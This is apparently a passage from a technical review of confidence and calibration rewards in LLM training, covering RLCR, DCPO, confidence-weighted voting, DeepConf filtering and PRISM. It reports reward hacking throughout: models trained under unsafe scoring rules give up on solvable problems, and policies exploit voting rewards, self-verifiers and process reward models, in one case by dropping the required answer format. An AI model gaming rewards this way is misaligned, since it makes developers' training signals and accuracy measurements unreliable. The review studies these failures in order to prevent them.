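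RLCR only just passes, because f(0) and g(0) are both 0. Doubling the Brier penalty lowers f(0) to −1, and using the log score lowers it to minus infinity, so both fail. Damani and colleagues had already noted that the log score doesn't reward correctness and that a bounded rule can replace the Brier score. But the doubled Brier penalty is bounded and still fails, so the reward for correctness must also be large enough to outweigh the penalty.

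Safe schemes can also be described using Kalai and colleagues' exam. If a wrong answer on that exam loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. Tan and colleagues prove that every safe scheme is a weighted sum of such exams with different thresholds t, plus fixed offsets. In RLCR, the exam with threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), and the model counts as having answered every exam whose threshold is below its stated confidence.

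### Which schemes models hacked

Tan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each scheme on four datasets, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
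| RLCR | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Brier penalty doubled | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Log score, weight 1 | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Log score, weight 0.19 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 65.4% |

Training on either scoring rule without a reward for correctness left accuracy near zero on every dataset. With a correctness reward, the two unsafe schemes wiped out accuracy on DeepMath. On the modified HotpotQA, the relative loss in accuracy was largest on the hardest questions, as the theory predicts. Late in training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

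Giving up can be a good response to a question the model would almost certainly get wrong. But on DeepMath, the model gave up on problems it could otherwise have solved more than 40% of the time. Developers who want abstention can choose the confidence threshold deliberately, and Tan and colleagues show how to adjust a safe scheme so that giving up is the better choice only below that threshold.

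The theory does not predict every result. Under the doubled Brier penalty, giving up earns a higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is below one half, yet accuracy on BigMath's hard problems barely changed. One possible explanation is that the model uses the same parameters for all questions, so it learns to give up only if doing so increases the reward on most of them. With the correctness reward, accuracy averaged over the difficulty levels was about 45% on DeepMath and 42% on the modified HotpotQA, but at least 65% on the other two datasets. All the large drops in accuracy occurred on DeepMath and the modified HotpotQA. Four datasets are too few to establish this explanation, and Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when hacking occurs.

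The log score needs both a limit on the stated confidence and a small weight. Clipping the confidence so that it can't reach 0 or 1 is a common way to bound the score, but it was not enough here. Every run, including the hacked ones, converted the model's whole-number confidence into a value between 1/202 and 201/202. At the lowest value, with a weight of 1, a right answer received a reward of 1 − ln 202, or −4.3, while a wrong answer received just under 0, so the model had an incentive to answer wrongly. Reducing the weight to 1/ln 202, about 0.19, raised the reward for the right answer to 0 and removed that incentive. Accuracy then stayed close to that of the correctness-only run.

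A safe scheme doesn't guarantee good training, because the theorem identifies the best policy without showing that training will reach it. One scheme that passes the test gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, which punishes overconfidence heavily. With this reward, accuracy on DeepMath's easy problems was 33%, compared with 53% for the correctness-only reward. An attempt with a 40% chance of success and accurately stated confidence earns only 0.09 on average, so the incentive to try is positive but weak.

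### The claimed conflict between accuracy and calibration

Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals conflict in an overconfident model even when the scoring rule is proper. Their Proposition 4.2 considers a single question. Let J be the policy's accuracy on it, R(y) the correctness of response y (1 or 0), φ(y) the confidence attached to that response, and C the average of φ over all responses. The argument has three premises:

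- The model is overconfident, so C is greater than J.
- Right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so R and φ have a positive covariance.
- The calibration loss ℓ(C, J) increases with C whenever C exceeds J.

Raising accuracy moves probability to right responses. Because these are the more confident ones, average confidence rises too. Reducing the calibration loss, however, requires average confidence to fall. Ma and colleagues conclude that the two gradients point in opposing directions. They measure this with an inner product that compares gradients by their effect on the policy's probabilities:

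−(∂ℓ/∂C) × Cov(R, φ) < 0

The loss compares C with J, and J also changes when the policy changes. However, the proof in Appendix A.2 differentiates the loss only through C. It cites an "Assumption 3" at this step, but the proposition lists only two numbered assumptions.

Including the missing term can reverse the result. With the squared loss (C − J)² and a policy that can adjust the probability of each response freely, the inner product becomes

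2(C − J) × J(1 − J) × (1 − m)

Here m is the average confidence in right responses minus the average confidence in wrong ones. In an overconfident model m is below 1, so the product is positive and the goals agree. For example, if accuracy is 0.4 and average confidence is 0.9 in right responses and 0.8 in wrong ones, the formula in the paper gives −0.02 and the full formula gives +0.19. In this case, moving probability to right responses raises accuracy ten times as fast as it raises average confidence, so the gap between them narrows.

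The conflict exists if training treats the accuracy target as a fixed number, but RLCR instead bases its penalty on whether each response was right. In the same example, a right response with a confidence of 0.9 loses 0.01 and a wrong one with 0.8 loses 0.64, so the calibration term also favours right answers. It favours wrong answers only at low confidence, where the correctness reward outweighs it. If RLCR lowers accuracy in practice, there must be another cause, perhaps the smaller reward for success on hard questions.

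### Separating the two rewards

Ma and colleagues propose Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), which applies different rewards to different parts of a response. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The tokens before the marker get the ordinary GRPO advantage for correctness, and the confidence tokens get a separate advantage based on

−|stated confidence − target|

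The target for the model's stated confidence is halfway between the group's accuracy and the correctness of the individual rollout. If two of eight rollouts are right, the target is 0.625 for the right ones and 0.125 for the wrong ones. Group accuracy makes the target less noisy, while individual correctness teaches the model to distinguish its right rollouts from its wrong ones. Separating the calibration reward from the answer tokens also prevents the hack described above, because those tokens get no reward when the model gives a wrong answer with accurate confidence.

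However, absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, as Tan and colleagues point out. In the example, a model that can't tell its right rollouts from its wrong ones has a 0.25 chance of being right, but it minimises its expected error by always writing 0.125, the more common target. Ma and colleagues' theorem on the accuracy of DCPO's confidence assumes a strictly proper rule, so it does not cover the reward they used.

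Ma and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-8B, averaging the results over five maths benchmarks. All the ECE values in the table are for stated confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO was only slightly better calibrated than RLCR, so its main advantage is accuracy. How much accuracy RLCR loses depends on which GRPO result it is compared with. GRPO scored 60.4% when the prompt did not ask for a confidence, 3.9 points more than RLCR, but it was only 0.9 points ahead when both models had to state one. The largest difference was on AIME 2024, where RLCR scored 32.8% and GRPO 40.0%, but the test has only 30 problems, so the gap is about two answers.

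The results were similar on other benchmarks. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-14B had an accuracy of 43.3% and an ECE of 0.211 with DCPO, compared with 38.3% and 0.224 with RLCR. On three programming benchmarks, DCPO matched GRPO's average accuracy of about 51% and lowered ECE from 0.287 to 0.175.

An ablation supports separating the rewards more directly. Without the separation, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258, so the rewards can interfere with each other in practice, even though Proposition 4.2 doesn't establish why. Using only group accuracy as the target left accuracy almost unchanged but raised ECE to 0.209.

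Another method, RLCM, rewards a confidence margin along the chain of reasoning. Rewarding the margin alone would not calibrate a model, because a margin is only a difference. For example, confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 have the same margin as 0.5 and 0.2.

### Stated confidence in new domains

All the scoring-rule methods train the model on a checker's verdicts, so it learns to predict whether the checker will accept its answer. Tan and colleagues list grading errors as a limitation for this reason. If a checker always accepts a wrong shortcut, the model scores best by stating 100% confidence in answers that use it.

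With a reliable checker, part of the skill carries over to other subjects. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR's AUROC was 0.69 on that dataset and 0.68 on six new ones, so its confidence ranked answers almost equally well. But its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. The maths-trained model did worse on both measures when tested on new datasets, with AUROC falling from 0.67 to 0.60 and ECE rising from 0.10 to 0.25. Both models were still much better calibrated on new datasets than their RLVR counterparts, whose ECE was 0.46 and 0.49.

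Models trained with RLCR can still be overconfident, which shows when they give contradictory answers to the same question. If only one answer can be right, a model's average confidences in its different answers should add up to no more than 1. Damani and colleagues found that the totals for RLCR models clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on new datasets, though by less than the totals for RLVR models.

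"Beyond Binary Rewards" suggests that RLCR generalises better than a separate classifier because one model both solves the problem and judges the solution, and because its confidence has to keep adapting as its accuracy improves during training. Reasoning about uncertainty may also help, since RLCR's ECE on the new datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26 when the model skipped that reasoning. The experiment did not test the other two explanations.

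### The effect on token-level signals

Neither RLCR nor DCPO rewards accurate token probabilities, and both keep the correctness reward, which tends to push the probabilities of answer tokens toward 1. A model whose reasoning leads to 41 can therefore give the token "41" a probability of 0.99 and then state a confidence of 0.4.

There is little direct evidence on this point. Ma and colleagues evaluated RLCR and DCPO only on stated confidence, and in their main comparison, Damani and colleagues measured answer-token probability in the RLVR model but not in the RLCR model. However, when Damani and colleagues took a weighted vote among the RLCR model's responses, weighting by stated confidence gave higher accuracy, averaged over seven datasets, than weighting by likelihood.

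Changing the token probabilities seems to require a reward or objective that includes them. CCGSPG, another method in Ma and colleagues' comparison, modifies the GRPO objective according to token-based confidence. Compared with GRPO, it raised the average AUROC of that confidence from 0.749 to 0.815, but it lowered ECE only from 0.248 to 0.230 and reduced accuracy from 60.4% to 57.6%.

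## What internal signals can be used for as supervision

The table orders the uses of confidence signals by how strongly each use pushes the output towards whatever the signal scores highest.

| Use | What the signal decides | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging answers | Which answers a person reviews | Wrong answers score lower than right ones across questions |
| Weighting votes | How much each rollout counts | Right rollouts score higher than wrong ones for the same question |
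| Filtering samples | Which rollouts vote at all | The right answer leads among the highest-scoring rollouts |
| Choosing training labels | What the model learns from | The chosen answers are right, or their errors do little harm elsewhere |
| Serving as reward | What every update reinforces | The ranking survives while training pushes the scores up |

### Why a signal that ranks well can still fail

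A high AUROC on a benchmark mainly supports the first use. Suppose a model gets nine of ten rollouts right on an easy question and two of ten on a hard one, and a signal assigns 0.9 to every rollout on the easy question and 0.5 to every rollout on the hard one. Its AUROC over all 20 rollouts is 0.85, so it is useful for sending the hard question to a reviewer. But it gives all rollouts on the same question the same score, so it cannot change the vote on either question.

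*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* computes AUROC separately for each problem and averages the results. It also cites measurements by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which the best-calibrated signal improved voting the least.

Picking a single rollout is even harder, because the result depends only on the highest-scoring one, while AUROC averages over all pairs. Du and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each MATH500 problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used each signal in both ways.

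| Signal | Accuracy of weighted vote | Accuracy of highest-scoring solution |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the final-answer tokens | 79.2% | 72.2% |
| The model's own yes-or-no verdict | 78.8% | 67.4% |
| Perplexity | 79.0% | 55.8% |

A plain majority vote scored 78.2%. The three signals look almost equally good as vote weights because the number of votes still decides most questions. Choosing a solution by perplexity alone, without votes, was probably worse than choosing at random, since the model scored 71.2% with one solution per problem in another of the paper's tests.

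An AUROC measured on the policy's rollouts before training may not hold during training, because each update changes both the rollouts and the scores.

### Flagging answers for review

Flagging answers for review doesn't change them, so a poor signal mostly wastes reviewers' time or gives them false reassurance. Flagging still needs a threshold, though, and thresholds transfer badly between models. Althoubi fitted a classifier on six signals from Gemma-3 models and applied it to Olmo-3 models. Its AUROC was 0.837, close to the 0.870 of a classifier fitted on Olmo-3, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for the Olmo-3 classifier. A reviewer could keep the ranking but would have to reset the threshold using labelled Olmo-3 answers.

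Some systems send doubtful questions to a stronger model instead of a person. In a test by Ding, cited by Althoubi, a system that routed questions among three models by confidence scored 0.36, compared with 0.40 when every question went to the middle model.

### Weighting votes

Althoubi compared plain majority voting with seven kinds of confidence-weighted voting. Six used one signal each, and the seventh used a fitted combination of all six. Across eight models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than the plain vote after correcting for the number of tests. Even without the correction, only five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

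The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of 65,576 decisions. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Because they differed so rarely, the significance tests had little power, so the lack of a significant improvement does not prove that the weights are useless. The small number of changed decisions is better evidence that the weights add little, because even if every change had corrected an error, accuracy would have risen by only 1.5 percentage points.

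Weighting the votes changes so few decisions because a minority answer needs higher weights to make up for having fewer votes. If five rollouts give one answer and three give another, the three win only if their average weight is more than 1.67 times that of the five. Scores averaged over thousands of tokens usually differ by much less.

Self-certainty can also be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* tested five reasoning models on four maths and science benchmarks. Among rollouts for the same problem, self-certainty had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.66 for GPT-OSS-120B but 0.32 to 0.41 for Ministral3-14B. Ministral's values are below 0.5, so weighting its votes by self-certainty would tend to favour its errors.

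The paper's own method regenerates the last quarter of each rollout once and gives extra weight to an answer that comes back. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and regeneration reproduces a right answer with probability r_C and a wrong one with probability r_W. Pairs in which the answer changes add the same weight to both sides and cancel out. With enough rollouts, the vote is right whenever the accuracy of a single rollout exceeds

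r_W / (r_C + r_W)

For GPT-OSS-120B on a set of olympiad-level science problems, the average rates were 66.0% and 22.3%, which gives a threshold of about 25%, whereas a plain vote needs more than 50%. This threshold is only a guide, because the rates vary between problems and real problems have more than two possible answers. In the experiments, the method used a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than majority voting to reach the accuracy at which majority voting levels off.

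### Filtering samples

Althoubi did not test filtering, which discards low-confidence rollouts before the vote. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a filter called DeepConf, which computes confidence from the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position. One version averages this confidence over only the last 2,048 tokens, where a rollout reaches its conclusion.

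For each problem, the researchers generated 4,096 rollouts, drew 512 of them and kept the most confident 10%, or about 51. They repeated the draw 64 times. In the table, the weighted vote uses average confidence over the whole rollout, and the filtered vote uses the last 2,048 tokens. HMMT is another maths competition.

| Model | Benchmark | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Filtered vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
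| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B | GPQA Diamond | 72.5% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 85.3% | 85.7% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, weighting alone changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points, which agrees with Althoubi's result. Filtering raised accuracy in 11 combinations and lowered it in three, with an average gain of 2.3 points. HMMT has only 30 problems, so the gain of 14.3 points is about four problems and the loss of 4.0 points is about one. Repeated draws from the same pool reduce sampling noise but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

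Filtering can overturn a majority when it keeps right and wrong rollouts at different rates. Suppose 40% of rollouts give the right answer and 60% give the same wrong one. If the filter keeps 15% of the right rollouts and 6.7% of the wrong ones, the right answer ends up with 60% of the votes. If those rates were reversed, a right answer that started with 60% would fall to 40%. Fu and colleagues warn that relying on very few rollouts is risky when a model is biased. They also offer a filter that keeps 90% of rollouts, which stayed within 1.5 points of the plain vote in 13 of the 14 combinations.

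DeepConf can also stop a rollout as soon as its confidence drops too low. This cut token use by up to 84.7%, so filtering can be worthwhile even when accuracy stays the same.

Later tests give mixed results. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), DeepConf-style voting with 128 rollouts differed only slightly from majority voting, except when a filter kept only 10% of the rollouts, or about 13. The paper's own signal was better at separating right from wrong rollouts, but it also changed few final answers.

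*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reports larger gains from weighting votes by how confidence changes during a rollout. Without filtering, this method beat majority voting by 5.4% on average and DeepConf's 10% filter by 1.7%, which implies that the filter also beat majority voting. Weighting can therefore help with some signals that Althoubi did not test.

The gains were small for agents that operate websites. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), the best DeepConf variant completed 43.8% of tasks on one benchmark, and majority voting completed 43.2%. On a second benchmark, DeepConf variants scored 18.3% to 24.7%, compared with 27.4% when a model chose among the proposed actions.

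### Choosing training labels

What a model learns from one question's training label carries over to other questions. Confidence can be a poor guide to which solutions to train on, even when all the candidates are correct. Du and colleagues sampled 30 solutions to each question in the MATH training set and trained Llama3-8B on correct ones with either the highest or the lowest confidence. The low-confidence solutions produced the better model, whichever of three models computed the confidence. The researchers suggest that these solutions contain more variety to learn from.

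Du and colleagues also used confidence to choose pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong, that differed greatly in confidence. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the right one. They used an answer key to determine which solution was right, so confidence influenced only the choice of examples. The model's accuracy at finding the correct solution among ten rose from 27.1% to 36.0% after one round and 38.7% after two. Its accuracy when solving MATH500 problems itself rose from 71.2% to 75.0%, then fell back to 71.4%.

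Without an answer key, the majority answer can serve as the label. Labels computed once before training keep their original errors, but the policy cannot influence them. If the developer recomputes them at every step, they change with the policy and become the voting reward.

### Rewards that held up on small datasets

He and colleagues found that training with the voting reward, which collapsed on a large dataset, could remain stable on a small one. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random sets of 32 to 16,384 maths problems. Every run had 600 updates, each using 32 problems, so the model saw each problem in the smallest set 600 times and each problem in the largest about once. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more ended in reward hacking. The results for the 32- and 512-problem sets were the same across three random seeds.

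He et al. suggest that a small training set makes the model memorise particular answers, while a large one changes its overall behaviour. To support this, they measured the KL divergence between the trained and original policies. After 600 steps, it was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice as high with 512. But they measured it on each run's own training problems, so it does not directly show how much behaviour changed on other problems. The collapse could also have caused the larger change, rather than resulted from it.

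Small runs may also use up their training signal. With 32 problems, nearly all rollouts soon agreed, so the voting reward approached 1 and the updates had little left to reinforce. A large dataset keeps supplying problems on which rollouts disagree, so training continues to push them toward agreement.

Test-time training fits these conditions because it adapts a model to the test questions without using their answers. He et al. trained the same model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023. The voting reward and the true reward both rose and then levelled off. Accuracy improved on AMC 2023 and on AIME 2024, which was not in the training data.

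In a more extreme test, the researchers chose 32 problems for which the most common answer among 64 responses was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. During training, the model voted with eight rollouts per problem. The winning answer was right for only one or two of the 32 problems at a few early steps, and for none after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

Almost none of the labels were correct, so correct labels cannot explain that gain. Training may have improved the model's answer format or strengthened methods that work on other problems, as in the single-problem runs. By the end of training, the majority answers to the 32 training problems were wrong, and the model's answers agreed with them more often. In test-time training, the user wants answers to the training problems, so a stable run does not guarantee useful answers.

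### Using collapse to predict the benefit of RLVR

Models differ in how long they can train on rewards from their own votes. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. Reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match the true ones, was near zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B but stayed above 0.8 throughout for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model from the Qwen family.

He and colleagues measured this difference with the Model Collapse Step, the first step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Among seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later improved more on AIME 2024 after ordinary RLVR.

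This is probably because both kinds of training depend on what the model can already do. A voting reward stays useful longer if right answers often win the vote, and RLVR has more to reinforce if right answers appear among the rollouts. The Model Collapse Step predicted the gains better than a common alternative, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts minus the success rate of a single attempt.

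The measurement also takes less compute than running RLVR on every candidate. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, or 662 steps in total. He and colleagues estimate that this used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full RLVR.

They also state that the method needs no correct answers, but their definition uses reward accuracy, which can't be computed without the true reward. A developer without labels would need another sign of collapse. The evidence is weak because three of the seven models collapsed by step 22 and the other four after step 110, so much of the correlation could come from the difference between these two groups. Collapse steps can be compared only between runs with the same settings.

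### Anchoring the reward outside the policy's confidence

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. He et al. used this to train models on Countdown, a puzzle where given numbers must be combined to reach a target. The model wrote an expression and was then prompted to check whether the expression was correct. Training on 4,000 puzzles with a reward based on this self-verification led to higher accuracy than rewarding average log-probability.

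The policy began to exploit its verifier. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, then recovered and stayed above 0.5, while the true reward kept rising. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80% and worked with both tested verification prompts, while the base version worked with only one. In self-verification, nothing checks the model's verdict, so a calculation error that the model makes both when solving and when checking still earns a reward.

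Running code checks an answer without relying on the model's judgment. The Absolute Zero system, for example, creates programming tasks and obtains the reference answers by executing programs. Tests check only the inputs they contain, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong. A compiler does not become a weaker verifier as the model improves, as He et al. argue, but a fixed set of tests can become a worse proxy if training produces more wrong programs that pass.

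Proof assistants such as Lean check every step of a formal proof, but not whether the formal statement matches the original question. This matters for systems such as AlphaProof, which trained on millions of automatically translated problems. If a translation drops a condition, a valid proof may answer a different question.

### Combining confidence with a process reward model

When neither code nor a formal proof is available, another model can grade the reasoning. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. *PRISM* (Ghimire, Feng and colleagues, 2026) showed that internal signals performed poorly alone, then combined a PRM with self-certainty.

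They first trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH for 300 steps with token entropy, average log-probability or self-certainty as the reward. Accuracy rose and then fell in all three runs. The rolling correlation between the average reward and true accuracy averaged close to zero for each reward. This average can hide a positive correlation early in training and a negative one later, but developers still cannot use the reward to monitor accuracy.

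In a separate test on MATH-500, Ghimire and colleagues measured how well the scores distinguished right from wrong responses. Their effect sizes equal AUROC, because each is the Mann–Whitney statistic divided by the number of right–wrong pairs. Self-certainty had an AUROC of 0.44 in the original model, slightly worse than chance, while the PRM reached 0.89.

Yet training on the PRM alone also went wrong. Its reward kept rising while measured accuracy fell, because the model stopped putting final answers in the required box. The checker then scored those answers as wrong whether or not the reasoning was sound. Self-certainty had the opposite strength, since it quickly taught the model to use the format. PRISM therefore computes a separate advantage for each reward and adds them:

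A = A_PRM + γ · A_self-certainty

γ is the weight on self-certainty. The table shows accuracy after about six passes through the training data. The 3B model was trained on MATH and the 7B model on DAPO-17k, which is harder.

| Training | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 57.8% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| GRPO with true answers | 84.6% | 67.2% | 67.9% | 72.0% |
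| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 1.1% | 12.4% | 46.6% | 69.8% |
| PRM | 74.6% | 62.0% | 51.4% | 58.0% |
| PRISM | 82.3% | 63.6% | 84.3% | 73.2% |

Ghimire and colleagues report that PRISM outperformed Intuitor by an average of about 34 points across three benchmarks. About four fifths of that lead comes from the 3B model, on which Intuitor had collapsed. For the 7B model on MATH-500, the lead was only 3.4 points. PRISM also preserved some information in the confidence signal. After training, self-certainty had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.59 after Intuitor.

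PRISM has no reliable way to catch an error that the PRM misses. Self-certainty may miss the error too, or may reward it. Ghimire and colleagues acknowledge that the PRM's ability limits the method and that they cannot guarantee it avoids reward hacking.

### Tests before use

Before relying on a signal, a developer should test it on labelled problems as hard as those it will be used on, because correct answers can be so rare on hard problems that even a confident answer is likely to be wrong. The test should measure the decisions made with the signal as well as how well it ranks answers. If the signal is used for voting, its accuracy should be compared with that of a plain majority vote on the same rollouts. The labelled problems should also differ from those used to fit the signal. Althoubi's combination of six signals averaged 0.012 higher AUROC than agreement across all five benchmarks,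 but it had no advantage on the four that were not used for fitting.

Developers should also check the signal's direction for each model and type of problem. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model, treating lower token entropy over the answer as higher confidence gave an AUROC of 0.389 on MATH-500 and 0.803 on AIME. Reversing the sign would raise the MATH-500 result to 0.611 but lower the AIME result to 0.197.

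Comparing a complicated signal with response length shows whether it adds any information. Shorter responses were more often right in Althoubi's data, and length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 on MATH-500. The number of hedging words, such as "maybe" and "wait", seemed informative for Qwen3-8B, with an AUROC of 0.807, but this fell to 0.474 after Althoubi removed the effect of length. The AUROC of length was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other benchmarks, so a signal that merely tracks length is likely to lose accuracy on new problems too.

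If the signal serves as a reward, these checks must continue throughout training with fresh labelled questions. The policy should not train on these questions, and reusing them to choose checkpoints would gradually make the results too optimistic. With 200 new questions per check and accuracy near 70%, the difference between two checks has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so a ten-point fall would probably stand out but a three-point fall would not. The checks should record missing or badly formatted answers separately, because PRISM's PRM-only run shows that a model can lose measured accuracy by failing to box its answers.
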